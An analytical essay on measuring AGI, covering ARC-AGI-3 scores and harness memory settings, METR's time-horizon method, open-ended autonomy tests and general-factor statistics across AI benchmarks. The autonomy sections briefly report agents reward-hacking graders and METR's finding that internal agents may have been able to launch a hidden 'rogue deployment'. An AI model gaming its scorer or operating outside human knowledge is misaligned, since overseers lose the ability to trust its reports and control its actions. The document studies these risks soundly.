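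The foundation published only 25 games and kept 110 private to make training on lookalikes less useful. The private games are harder and use mostly different mechanics. Half of them are "semi-private", meaning they are used to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. It counts how many actions the AI takes on each level and compares this with a human baseline, which is the number taken by the middle person among those who completed the level. The score for a level is

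(human actions / AI actions)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores 25%, and if it takes 100, it scores 1%. In a five-level game, the last level counts five times as much as the first. The total score is the average over all games.

A typical person would not necessarily score 100%, even though the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. Some people give up, and a person who finishes in twice the baseline number of actions gets only a quarter of the marks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's own records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A system that scores near 100% is therefore well above the average tester.

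The score also leaves out most of what Chollet's definition includes. It penalises wasted moves, which are a form of experience, but does not count training before the test or thinking between moves. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the series, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

### The two scores for GPT-6 Astra

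At launch, the best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and OpenAI investigated why the score was so low when the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. It found that the foundation's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

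OpenAI changed two settings, one to retain the reasoning and the other to replace deletion with compaction, in which the model continues from a summary of the earlier record. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

When OpenAI released Astra in September, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it with two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward any notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness retains the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The foundation also varied the reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

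| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

In the Standard harness, increasing reasoning effort alone raised the score by 24 percentage points. It also made the test cheaper, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves. With the adapter, effort hardly mattered, and Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none" (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). This is hard to explain if the improvement came from retained reasoning, since a model that does no extra reasoning should have little to retain. Compaction, or a fuller record of past moves, may account for much of the improvement.

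Constantin also points out that many reports, including one on the same site, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% although the two models used different harnesses. But the article's headline credits the harness and not the model, which overstates the harness's role. Astra was much better than Sol on two other comparisons. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the ones on which Astra scored 99.9%.

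### Whether memory is part of the capability

The best reason to count memory as part of the capability is that the human players had it. A person who forgot her plan after every move and had to reconstruct it from a few notes would also do badly. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and people learn a game by remembering what they have tried. Chollet wrote in 2019 that his definition of intelligence includes memory. OpenAI adds that the products people use, such as ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, already retain reasoning and use compaction.

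The main argument for the Standard harness is that it treats every company's model alike. Outsiders cannot read the reasoning that the adapter preserves, and each company manages memory differently, so a difference between two adapter scores may come from the surrounding software. The choice of harness also affects the ranking. In the December results that Faisal reports, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with the Standard harness at 81.2%, ahead of OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%, but Astra scored 100% with an adapter.

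Another reason the foundation distrusted harnesses is that people can build their own understanding of the games into them. Before launch, a team at Duke University built a harness while looking at three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a further game the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness had evidently supplied a strategy that suited only some games, and a score obtained this way partly measures the ingenuity of the people who built the harness.

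This objection is weak against retained reasoning and compaction, because neither contains advice about games and OpenAI uses both for all kinds of work. The foundation predicted in its technical report that the most general ideas from harnesses would end up inside commercial models. Memory is therefore part of the ability to learn as efficiently as a person, and Astra's adapter score measures that ability better than the Standard score does. The Standard score is still useful for comparing companies' models under equal conditions.

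Other harnesses are harder to classify. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and use it to plan. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, and describes the design as general-purpose. Writing down a theory and testing it is useful well beyond games, but a model told to do this doesn't have to discover the method itself. One way to test how general such a harness is would be to use it, unchanged, for unfamiliar work unrelated to games.

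Astra's efficiency also depends on which resource testers count. ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But people were far more efficient by cost. The Astra run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid people roughly $20 per attempt.

### Why a saturated test does not establish AGI

Once scores approach 100%, a test is saturated and can no longer distinguish better systems from worse ones. The foundation's definition covers *any* skill a human can acquire, and the games are a small sample of those skills, so it does not conclude that systems with such scores are AGI. The games involve no language or other people, and most take a person only a few minutes. Aguilera Briones warns that a definition tied too closely to one class of puzzle will end up measuring aptitude for that class.

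On these tests, failure is more informative than success. If ordinary people can pick up a skill quickly and an AI system can't, the system does not meet the foundation's definition, however well it does elsewhere. Success removes only one reason for denying that the system meets it. The foundation accordingly says that its tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and calls that gap "definitionally a moving target". On this reasoning, AGI arrives when people who look hard can no longer find a skill that humans learn more efficiently than AI. This is coherent, but it makes the scores easy to misread, because a test aimed at whatever AI still does badly will produce low scores at first, even for a very capable system. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in about six months, and it is hard to believe that general intelligence rose from almost nothing to the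 human level in that time.

Sceptics of AI have often been accused of moving the goalposts, because they stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Chollet answers that skill at chess was never the goal, and that people mistook it for intelligence because the two go together in humans. He has a point, but his supporters could say the same about any test that a machine passes. Bridgman would have treated each new test procedure as a new concept. For those who reject that view, replacing a test refines the definition if there is independent evidence that systems could pass the old test without the ability it was meant to measure, and if the new test measures that ability better.

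The move away from static puzzles partly meets this standard. Gemini's use of the colour codes is independent evidence that the old format had become familiar, and hiding most of the new games is a reasonable remedy. But ARC-AGI-3 also requires players to choose their own goals, which adds to the construct rather than just measuring it better. In the 2019 definition, the task supplies a score and the system learns to do well on it.

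The next version may be harder to defend. Faisal reports that the foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027 to test the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. The foundation cites the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, as a sign that AI can work exhaustively through problems once somebody has formalised them. Very few people could have produced that proof. If it does not count as invention, the foundation will need to explain what does and show that ordinary people can do it. Otherwise ARC-AGI-4 will no longer test skills that people find easy to learn, which is what made failure on the earlier versions good evidence against AGI.

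## Definitions based on autonomous work

Most ARC-AGI-3 games take a person only a few minutes. Much of the work people want AI to do takes days or weeks, and a system that learns quickly may still lose track of a long project or need repeated correction. Some researchers therefore judge AI by how much it can do without help. The phrase "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's Charter reflects the same idea.

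Autonomy affects how useful a system is because supervision takes time. In the GDPval tests, checking GPT-5's work took far longer than producing it. A manager who could safely skip the review could run a hundred copies of the model at once. Long tasks are hard because mistakes accumulate. An agent (an AI system that works through a series of steps) that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To do better, it has to notice and correct its errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which early errors made later ones more likely in models that answered without extended reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3 stayed fairly accurate up to the hundredth turn when it reasoned before answering.

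Autonomy also affects how dangerous a system is, because a person can stop a harmful plan if they approve every step, but not if they don't know about it. METR, a research non-profit, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), the agents these companies used internally may have been able and motivated to launch a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without any person knowing. Ordinary benchmarks are of little use for assessing this risk. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis of nearly 195,000 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

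Proposals for measuring autonomy differ in the tasks they use. METR gives AI systems long tasks with definite right answers. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested an open-ended goal, turning $100,000 into $1 million. Other proposals test whether AI can do AI research.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposed measuring a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

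METR's current method starts with how long people take to do its 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier. The times range from a few seconds to about 30 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, and then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, the human time is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours.

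The AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR's staff look for reward hacks, in which the agent gets the scorer to report a success without doing the task. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and p is the probability that the agent succeeds at it. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when p is 50%, 1.39 when it is 80% and 4.60 when it is 99%. A more capable agent has a higher α. The slope β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. METR's 50% horizon is the value of t at which the log-odds are 0, and its 80% horizon is the value at which they are 1.39.

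METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The estimates for older models are steadier and make a better example.

### A worked example

METR gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 137 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) cites METR's report on the model for an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. METR has since corrected an error in its analysis, so these figures only illustrate the arithmetic.

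Going from 25 to 137 minutes takes log₂(137/25) ≈ 2.45 doublings. Over that range the log-odds fall by 1.39, so β is 1.39/2.45, or about 0.56 per doubling. The line predicts that GPT-5 will succeed at 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. To reach 99%, the log-odds have to rise by 4.60 from the 50% point, which requires halving the task length 8.1 times, to 29 seconds.

The table adds Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model for which METR reported horizons of about 55 and 20 minutes. The last two rows extend each model's line beyond the figures METR reported.

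| Success rate | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 95% (extrapolated) | 3.7 minutes | 6.4 minutes |
| 99% (extrapolated) | 29 seconds | 1.9 minutes |

GPT-5 has the longer horizon at the reported success rates, but at 99% the horizon of the older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is four times as long. This is weak evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more reliable, because a small error in either slope grows as the line is extended. Nguyen and Fithian found that the fit predicts new results better when every model has the same slope, so much of the difference in slope between these two models may be noise. With a shared slope, the ranking would be the same at every success rate.

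METR says it does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and time, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result. For example, if the scorer wrongly rejected correct work on 2% of tasks, even a perfect agent could not reach 99%.

The choice of success rate matters for any threshold based on the horizon. If a rule applied to models with a horizon of at least one hour, GPT-5 would be well over the line at a 50% success rate and well under it at 80%. If horizons double every seven months, and the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon, as METR reports, models reach a given horizon at 80% about 17 months after they reach it at 50%. With a doubling time of four months, the delay is about 10 months.

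The right success rate depends on the consequences of failure. A 50% rate may be enough for a programmer who checks the code anyway, but a firm that lets an agent pay suppliers without review needs a much higher one. Someone using an agent to break into computers may be content with one success in ten, so a regulator worried about hacking might want a horizon measured at a success rate below 50%.

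A 50% success rate can reflect consistent success on some tasks and consistent failure on others, rather than an even chance on every attempt. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. All the runs of a given model on a given task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, while METR's simple curve would predict about 60%. Trying again therefore helps less than the success rate suggests, and a user who knew which tasks the model always completes could trust it with those.

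### How far the human times can be trusted

METR says that its time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI can work alone. Many people take a 12-hour horizon to mean 12 hours of independent work, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. METR wants tasks in which later steps depend on what the agent learned earlier, such as debugging a complicated system where each repair reveals another fault.

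METR had no usable human measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate. The measured times also leave out failed attempts. If two people finish a task in one hour and two others give up after five hours, METR records one hour, although the task was clearly hard. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failures into account raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the task times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. GPT-5's horizon could then be anything from one hour to more than five.

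The rate of growth is much more reliable. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too long by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would be affected if METR had recruited better people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data. The time horizon is therefore better suited to tracking progress than to deciding whether a model has passed a fixed number of hours.

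METR thinks its times probably overstate how long ordinary employees would take, because the people it hires to do the tasks know nothing about the project beforehand. It compares them to new recruits or freelancers. An employee who knows the code well might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

Even accurate human times may be a poor measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people two minutes are, on average, nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold increase. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls within the two-to-30-minute range, and the extrapolation to 99% crosses that range.

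Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each AI without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons matched them. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of ability at software tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. This is Michell's distinction between producing numbers and showing that equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the attribute.

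### Longer tasks and other kinds of work

METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't to locate the model on the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few were left that could show where its ability ended. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra, who works at METR, also declined to take the 12-hour figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because the suite has few very long tasks and the estimates of how long they take humans are more often guesses. The figure still changed her mind. Two months earlier she had expected the best horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by March that forecast seemed much too conservative to her.

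On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The researchers added tasks that take people far longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended ones. But tasks of several weeks are expensive to time, and the relationship between human time and difficulty may be different at that length.

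Another limitation is that nearly all the tasks involve software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer through its ordinary interface. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model can therefore have a horizon of a day in programming and a few minutes in another domain. Anyone who defines AGI by a single horizon has to specify the mixture of tasks, which again raises the problem of how to weight them.

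Time horizons hardly make sense in some areas. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, the time people needed was only weakly related to whether the AI succeeded. This is understandable, since a person has to watch a long video even to answer an easy question about it. Nguyen and Fithian cite another study that found the same weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

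### Passing the test and doing usable work

A program can score thousands of attempts cheaply, but it only checks what its author thought of. Code can pass every automatic test and still be so badly organised that it is hard to maintain. METR found that the performance of AI agents "drops substantially" when people judge the work as a whole. Automatic checks can also be too lenient. Caban reports that a review of ten agent benchmarks found flawed tasks in seven. In one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks, presumably because the right response was often to leave the booking unchanged.

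METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with complete instructions and a clear measure of success, while an employee may have to find out what a client wants and then persuade a colleague to help. In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Similarly, when Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, none met its standard for employees.

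In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the difference between tidy and messy work is enormous. He compares METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside their own companies. He estimates that the best models on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours by METR's measure. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compares the same models on both measures, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

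The exact ratios are uncertain, partly because Naam estimated these models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, instead of using METR's own measurements. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth were impossible or hopelessly vague, no system could reach an 80% success rate. But even if Naam's ratio is five times too high, a model with a horizon of a full working day on METR's tasks would manage little more than an hour of ordinary work at the same success rate.

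METR explains that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could take over every job, because the tasks cover a narrow range, the instructions are tidy, and the AI is compared with people new to the project. The horizon is most defensible as a measure of how well AI does self-contained software tasks.

### An open-ended goal

In 2023 Suleyman proposed testing an AI by giving it $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million in a few months through an online retail business. It would have to choose a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate prices and win customers, with human help only for things like legal approval. The test doesn't specify the steps, so developers can't train on the answers, and a plausible plan isn't enough to pass because the AI has to make the money. Suleyman called this ability "artificial capable intelligence" and regarded it as a stage on the way to AGI.

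Luck can also produce a tenfold return. A gambler who staked $100,000 on fair bets until it either became $1 million or ran out would succeed one time in ten. If a company let 20 such gamblers try, the chance that at least one passed would be 88%. Online retail is not pure chance, but some sellers get rich because a product happens to become fashionable. Repeating the test would help, since a gambler would pass at least three times in five less than 1% of the time. However, five attempts would require $500,000 in total, and each would take several months, so the developer may have replaced the model by the last one.

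Failure would be hard to interpret as well. Most people could not turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months, so a system that failed might still match or exceed ordinary human ability. The result also depends on the market. If a thousand copies of a successful system all sold the same sort of product, they would drive the price down and most would fail. A system that made its million by defrauding customers would pass unless the rules prohibited fraud.

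People have begun to test models on autonomous work informally. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, a professor of management, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business, among other ambitious projects, and called the model "almost" AGI. Trials like this can reveal abilities that no benchmark covers, but one person's trial does not give a success rate.

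### Automating AI research

AI research is the open-ended work that matters most to people worried about losing control of AI, because a system that could do all of it might build its own successors. Several companies therefore use progress towards automated research as a trigger for stricter safety measures. A system that fully automated this research would not necessarily be AGI, since it could be superb at designing and running experiments on a computer but not yet able to teach a class or plan a building. Some people would still treat full automation as the arrival of AGI because such a system could presumably develop whatever abilities it lacked, but that reasoning supports only the claim that automated research would soon lead to AGI.

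Evidence about AI research is also hard for outsiders to obtain. METR examined Anthropic's progress in October 2026 and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

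A doubling in research speed would not establish autonomy. Research might go twice as fast because AI did half of the work almost instantly and people did the rest, or because an AI assistant halved the time people needed for every task without ever completing a project alone. To tell these cases apart, evaluators have to check which parts of the work people still do.

Controlled experiments can at least isolate the effect of the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all tried to speed up the same model-training program. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave each of them eight hours of active working time. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covers a single task. It measures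 how much more one model helps than another, but it doesn't measure autonomous work, because the participants directed the work throughout.

### Whether autonomy is part of general capability

Autonomy and general capability can occur separately. A driverless taxi can work all day without instructions but can only drive, while a language model that answers questions about law, medicine and physics may do nothing until somebody types the next question. By the standard of discriminant evidence, measures of the two should therefore give somewhat different results, and if they don't, one of them is measuring the wrong thing.

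"Autonomous" can refer either to what a system is able to do or to what people let it do. A company can require an agent to ask for approval before every step, then remove the requirement the next day without changing the agent's abilities. If a definition of AGI required a system to operate without approval, the company could change whether the agent met the definition by changing that setting. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* avoids this problem by rating autonomy separately from performance and generality. It treats autonomy as something people choose when they deploy a system, although a more capable system makes more choices possible.

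The *ability* to complete long work unaided has a better claim to be part of general capability. It depends on planning, remembering what has happened and noticing mistakes, which all appear in some form on psychologists' lists of human abilities. A system without them would lack something most adults have, even if it knew far more facts. This is a good reason to give the ability more weight than Hendrycks and colleagues do, since they give planning a single point. But it does not justify defining AGI by autonomy alone, because a model that could run a software project for a year and do nothing else would still be narrow.

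A definition could require both by setting a minimum time horizon in each of many kinds of work. That would exclude the driverless taxi and the brilliant programmer, but it would also require reliable human completion times in areas where METR has found them to be a poor guide to difficulty. It is also unclear whether the horizons in different areas reflect a single ability to complete long projects. METR found that they have grown at similar rates, which is what a shared ability would produce. But newer models are better at almost everything, so the trends would look alike even if the underlying abilities were unrelated.

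## Whether there is one general capability to measure

AI models that do well on one test usually do well on others. People who think general capability is a real attribute treat this pattern as evidence for it. Their opponents reply that the word "general" groups together unlike abilities, and that a model's rank depends on which abilities testers include.

### Arguments for and against generality

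Agüera y Arcas, who dates AGI to the first large language models, treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first language models were general although, in Musser's words, "barely articulate". Agüera y Arcas thinks language makes the models general, because predicting the next word takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar. People who lose language through brain damage may still do mathematics and play chess, but he sees no such clear separation between language and reasoning in the models.

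The psychologist Alison Gopnik takes the opposite view. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* In her view, different problems call for different abilities, and these can conflict. Young children learn quickly because their minds change readily, but for the same reason they are poor long-term planners. If abilities conflict in this way, a system can't maximize them all at once, and a total score doesn't show which abilities are weaker as a result.

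In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) object that definitions of AGI present choices about values as technical ones. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. For example, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that language models had achieved the most important parts of AGI, while admitting that the models were bad at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that the two give no reason for treating arithmetic and accuracy as less important. Similarly, Legg and Hutter's definition counts the ability to achieve goals but not the ability to judge which goals are worth having. In 2025 Blili-Hamelin and others argued against using AGI as a guiding goal at all.

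The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied to this kind of criticism in 2026 that a vague destination can still give a clear direction from far away. A driver leaving Edinburgh for London can set off south without knowing where London begins. This is a good defence of AGI as a research goal, provided that the different definitions lie in the same direction. It is less helpful when a contract or law requires someone to decide whether AGI has been reached.

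### A general factor and its possible causes

Whether the definitions measure the same capability is partly a statistical question. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively, and proposed that one general factor accounts for this. In a one-factor model, each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor accounts for, and multiplying two tests' loadings gives the correlation the model predicts between them. If vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 and number series 0.6, the factor accounts for 64% of the variance in vocabulary scores and 36% in number series scores, and the model predicts a correlation of 0.48 between the two tests.

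Spearman's observation has held up very well in people, but it doesn't follow that one ability causes all the scores. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can arise from overlap. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. A factor analyst would find a general factor that accounts for half of the variance, which is close to the figure for people, even though no skill is common to all the tests. Abilities may also help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more from a mathematics textbook, so reading and mathematics scores come to correlate.

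Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes "psychometric g", the correlations among test scores, from "psychological g", a single capacity that would explain them. Only the second would meet Borsboom's requirement that the attribute cause the scores. If a single capacity drives every score, a model that improves on ten tests should also improve on an eleventh, but if the correlations come from overlapping skills, a developer could train the skills used in the ten tests without raising the eleventh score.

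### General factors in AI benchmarks

The largest study of the question by psychologists is Ilić and Gignac (2024), *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, which left 591. The models' scores on 12 tests of mathematics, reading, common sense and specialised knowledge all correlated positively with one another. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

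Part of this strength may come from the choice of tests. All 12 used text, and none tested spatial ability or memory span. But verbal tests given to people correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60, so the similarity of the tests probably doesn't explain all of it.

The human pattern transferred only in part. Ilić and Gignac first planned a model with four broad abilities from CHC theory beneath the general factor, but it produced negative variances, which are impossible. The model that fit had the general factor and one narrower factor that combined reading with specialised knowledge. They found this second model by making adjustments to fit the same data, so it still needs to be confirmed on a new sample.

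They called the general factor "artificial general ability" because they could not tell whether it reflected intelligence or achievement. Gignac and Szodorai (2024) had drawn this distinction a few months earlier in *Defining intelligence*. They define intelligence as the maximal capacity to complete *novel* tasks, so a student who does well after practising on past papers has shown achievement. By this standard, they thought there was much better evidence for artificial achievement than for artificial intelligence. The general factor can't distinguish the two, because heavy training on every school subject would also make scores rise together.

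Gignac and Szodorai also suggest using "AGI" for the shared variance itself, however capable the systems are. This usage would surprise most people, because it makes AGI a property of a population. If fifty pocket calculators had faults of varying severity, the ones that added reliably would also multiply and divide reliably, so a strong general factor would appear even though every calculator is narrow. If fifty systems could all do everything perfectly, their scores would not vary, so there would be no general factor. A general factor describes how systems differ, so even a strong one could not make any particular model AGI.

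A strong factor does partly answer the complaint about hidden values, however. Suppose two people disagree completely about what matters, and each picks six tests that the other rejects. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.73, their two averages will correlate at

6 × 0.73 / (1 + 5 × 0.73) ≈ 0.94

and they will rank the models almost identically. They can still disagree about the pass mark. The calculation also covers only abilities that correlate this well, and Ilić and Gignac had no data on several that people care about, such as long-term memory and physical skill.

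### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer looked for changes over time. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the combinations of model and benchmark had no score. He compared periods using four benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. The table gives the share of variance captured by the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models.

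| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Krakauer thinks general ability was most unified when every company was simply building larger models, and that it started to become less unified as the companies specialised. More than 40% of the fall from 92% to 64% happened before the reasoning models arrived, so they can't fully explain it.

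The last group's figure of 64% is compatible with no general factor at all, and also with a strong one. Krakauer checked his earlier periods by shuffling the scores between models, which destroys any real correlation. With seven models, the shuffled scores gave a first component of 64% or more one time in twenty. The last group has only four models, so chance would produce values that high even more often.

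He also reports a finding that would support Gopnik, though most of it follows from how the calculation works. After he removed the first component from 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a set of trade-offs, in which gains in one ability come at the expense of another. But the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average from its five scores. What is left must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −1/4. The pattern within the correlations is more interesting, because competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school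 arithmetic with programming, which suggests narrower abilities beneath the general one.

Newer and larger samples do not show a collapse. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used the July 2026 leaderboard of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The data covered 421 configurations, each a model at one level of reasoning effort, and 96 of them had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The benchmarks correlated at 0.79 on average, and the first component explained 79% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Its scores also came from Artificial Analysis, so it is weaker confirmation than it seems.

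The number of factors found depends on the rule for counting them. Zhu used a strict rule, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data would produce, and found one factor. Zhu cites earlier studies that found three factors in 29 models and, with a looser rule, eight factors in 60 models. Four of Zhu's 12 benchmarks, including GDPval, test paid work or multi-step tasks. These four did not form a separate factor, and they correlated with academic tests almost as strongly as with one another.

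Zhu then predicted the scores on each benchmark from those on the other eleven. For the four economic benchmarks, a plain average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance, although it disappeared with a family of prediction methods that fitted the data less well. A single average therefore captures most of the differences between these models on these tests, but it loses some information.

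### Why models are a poor sample

Scores on two benchmarks can correlate because newer models do better on both, even if the benchmarks don't measure a shared general ability. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly among primary school children because both increase with age. If differences between model generations make up three quarters of the variance in each of two benchmarks, and everything else about the scores is unrelated, the benchmarks will still correlate at 0.75. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimated the capability of 757 models and found a rank correlation of 0.88 with their release dates.

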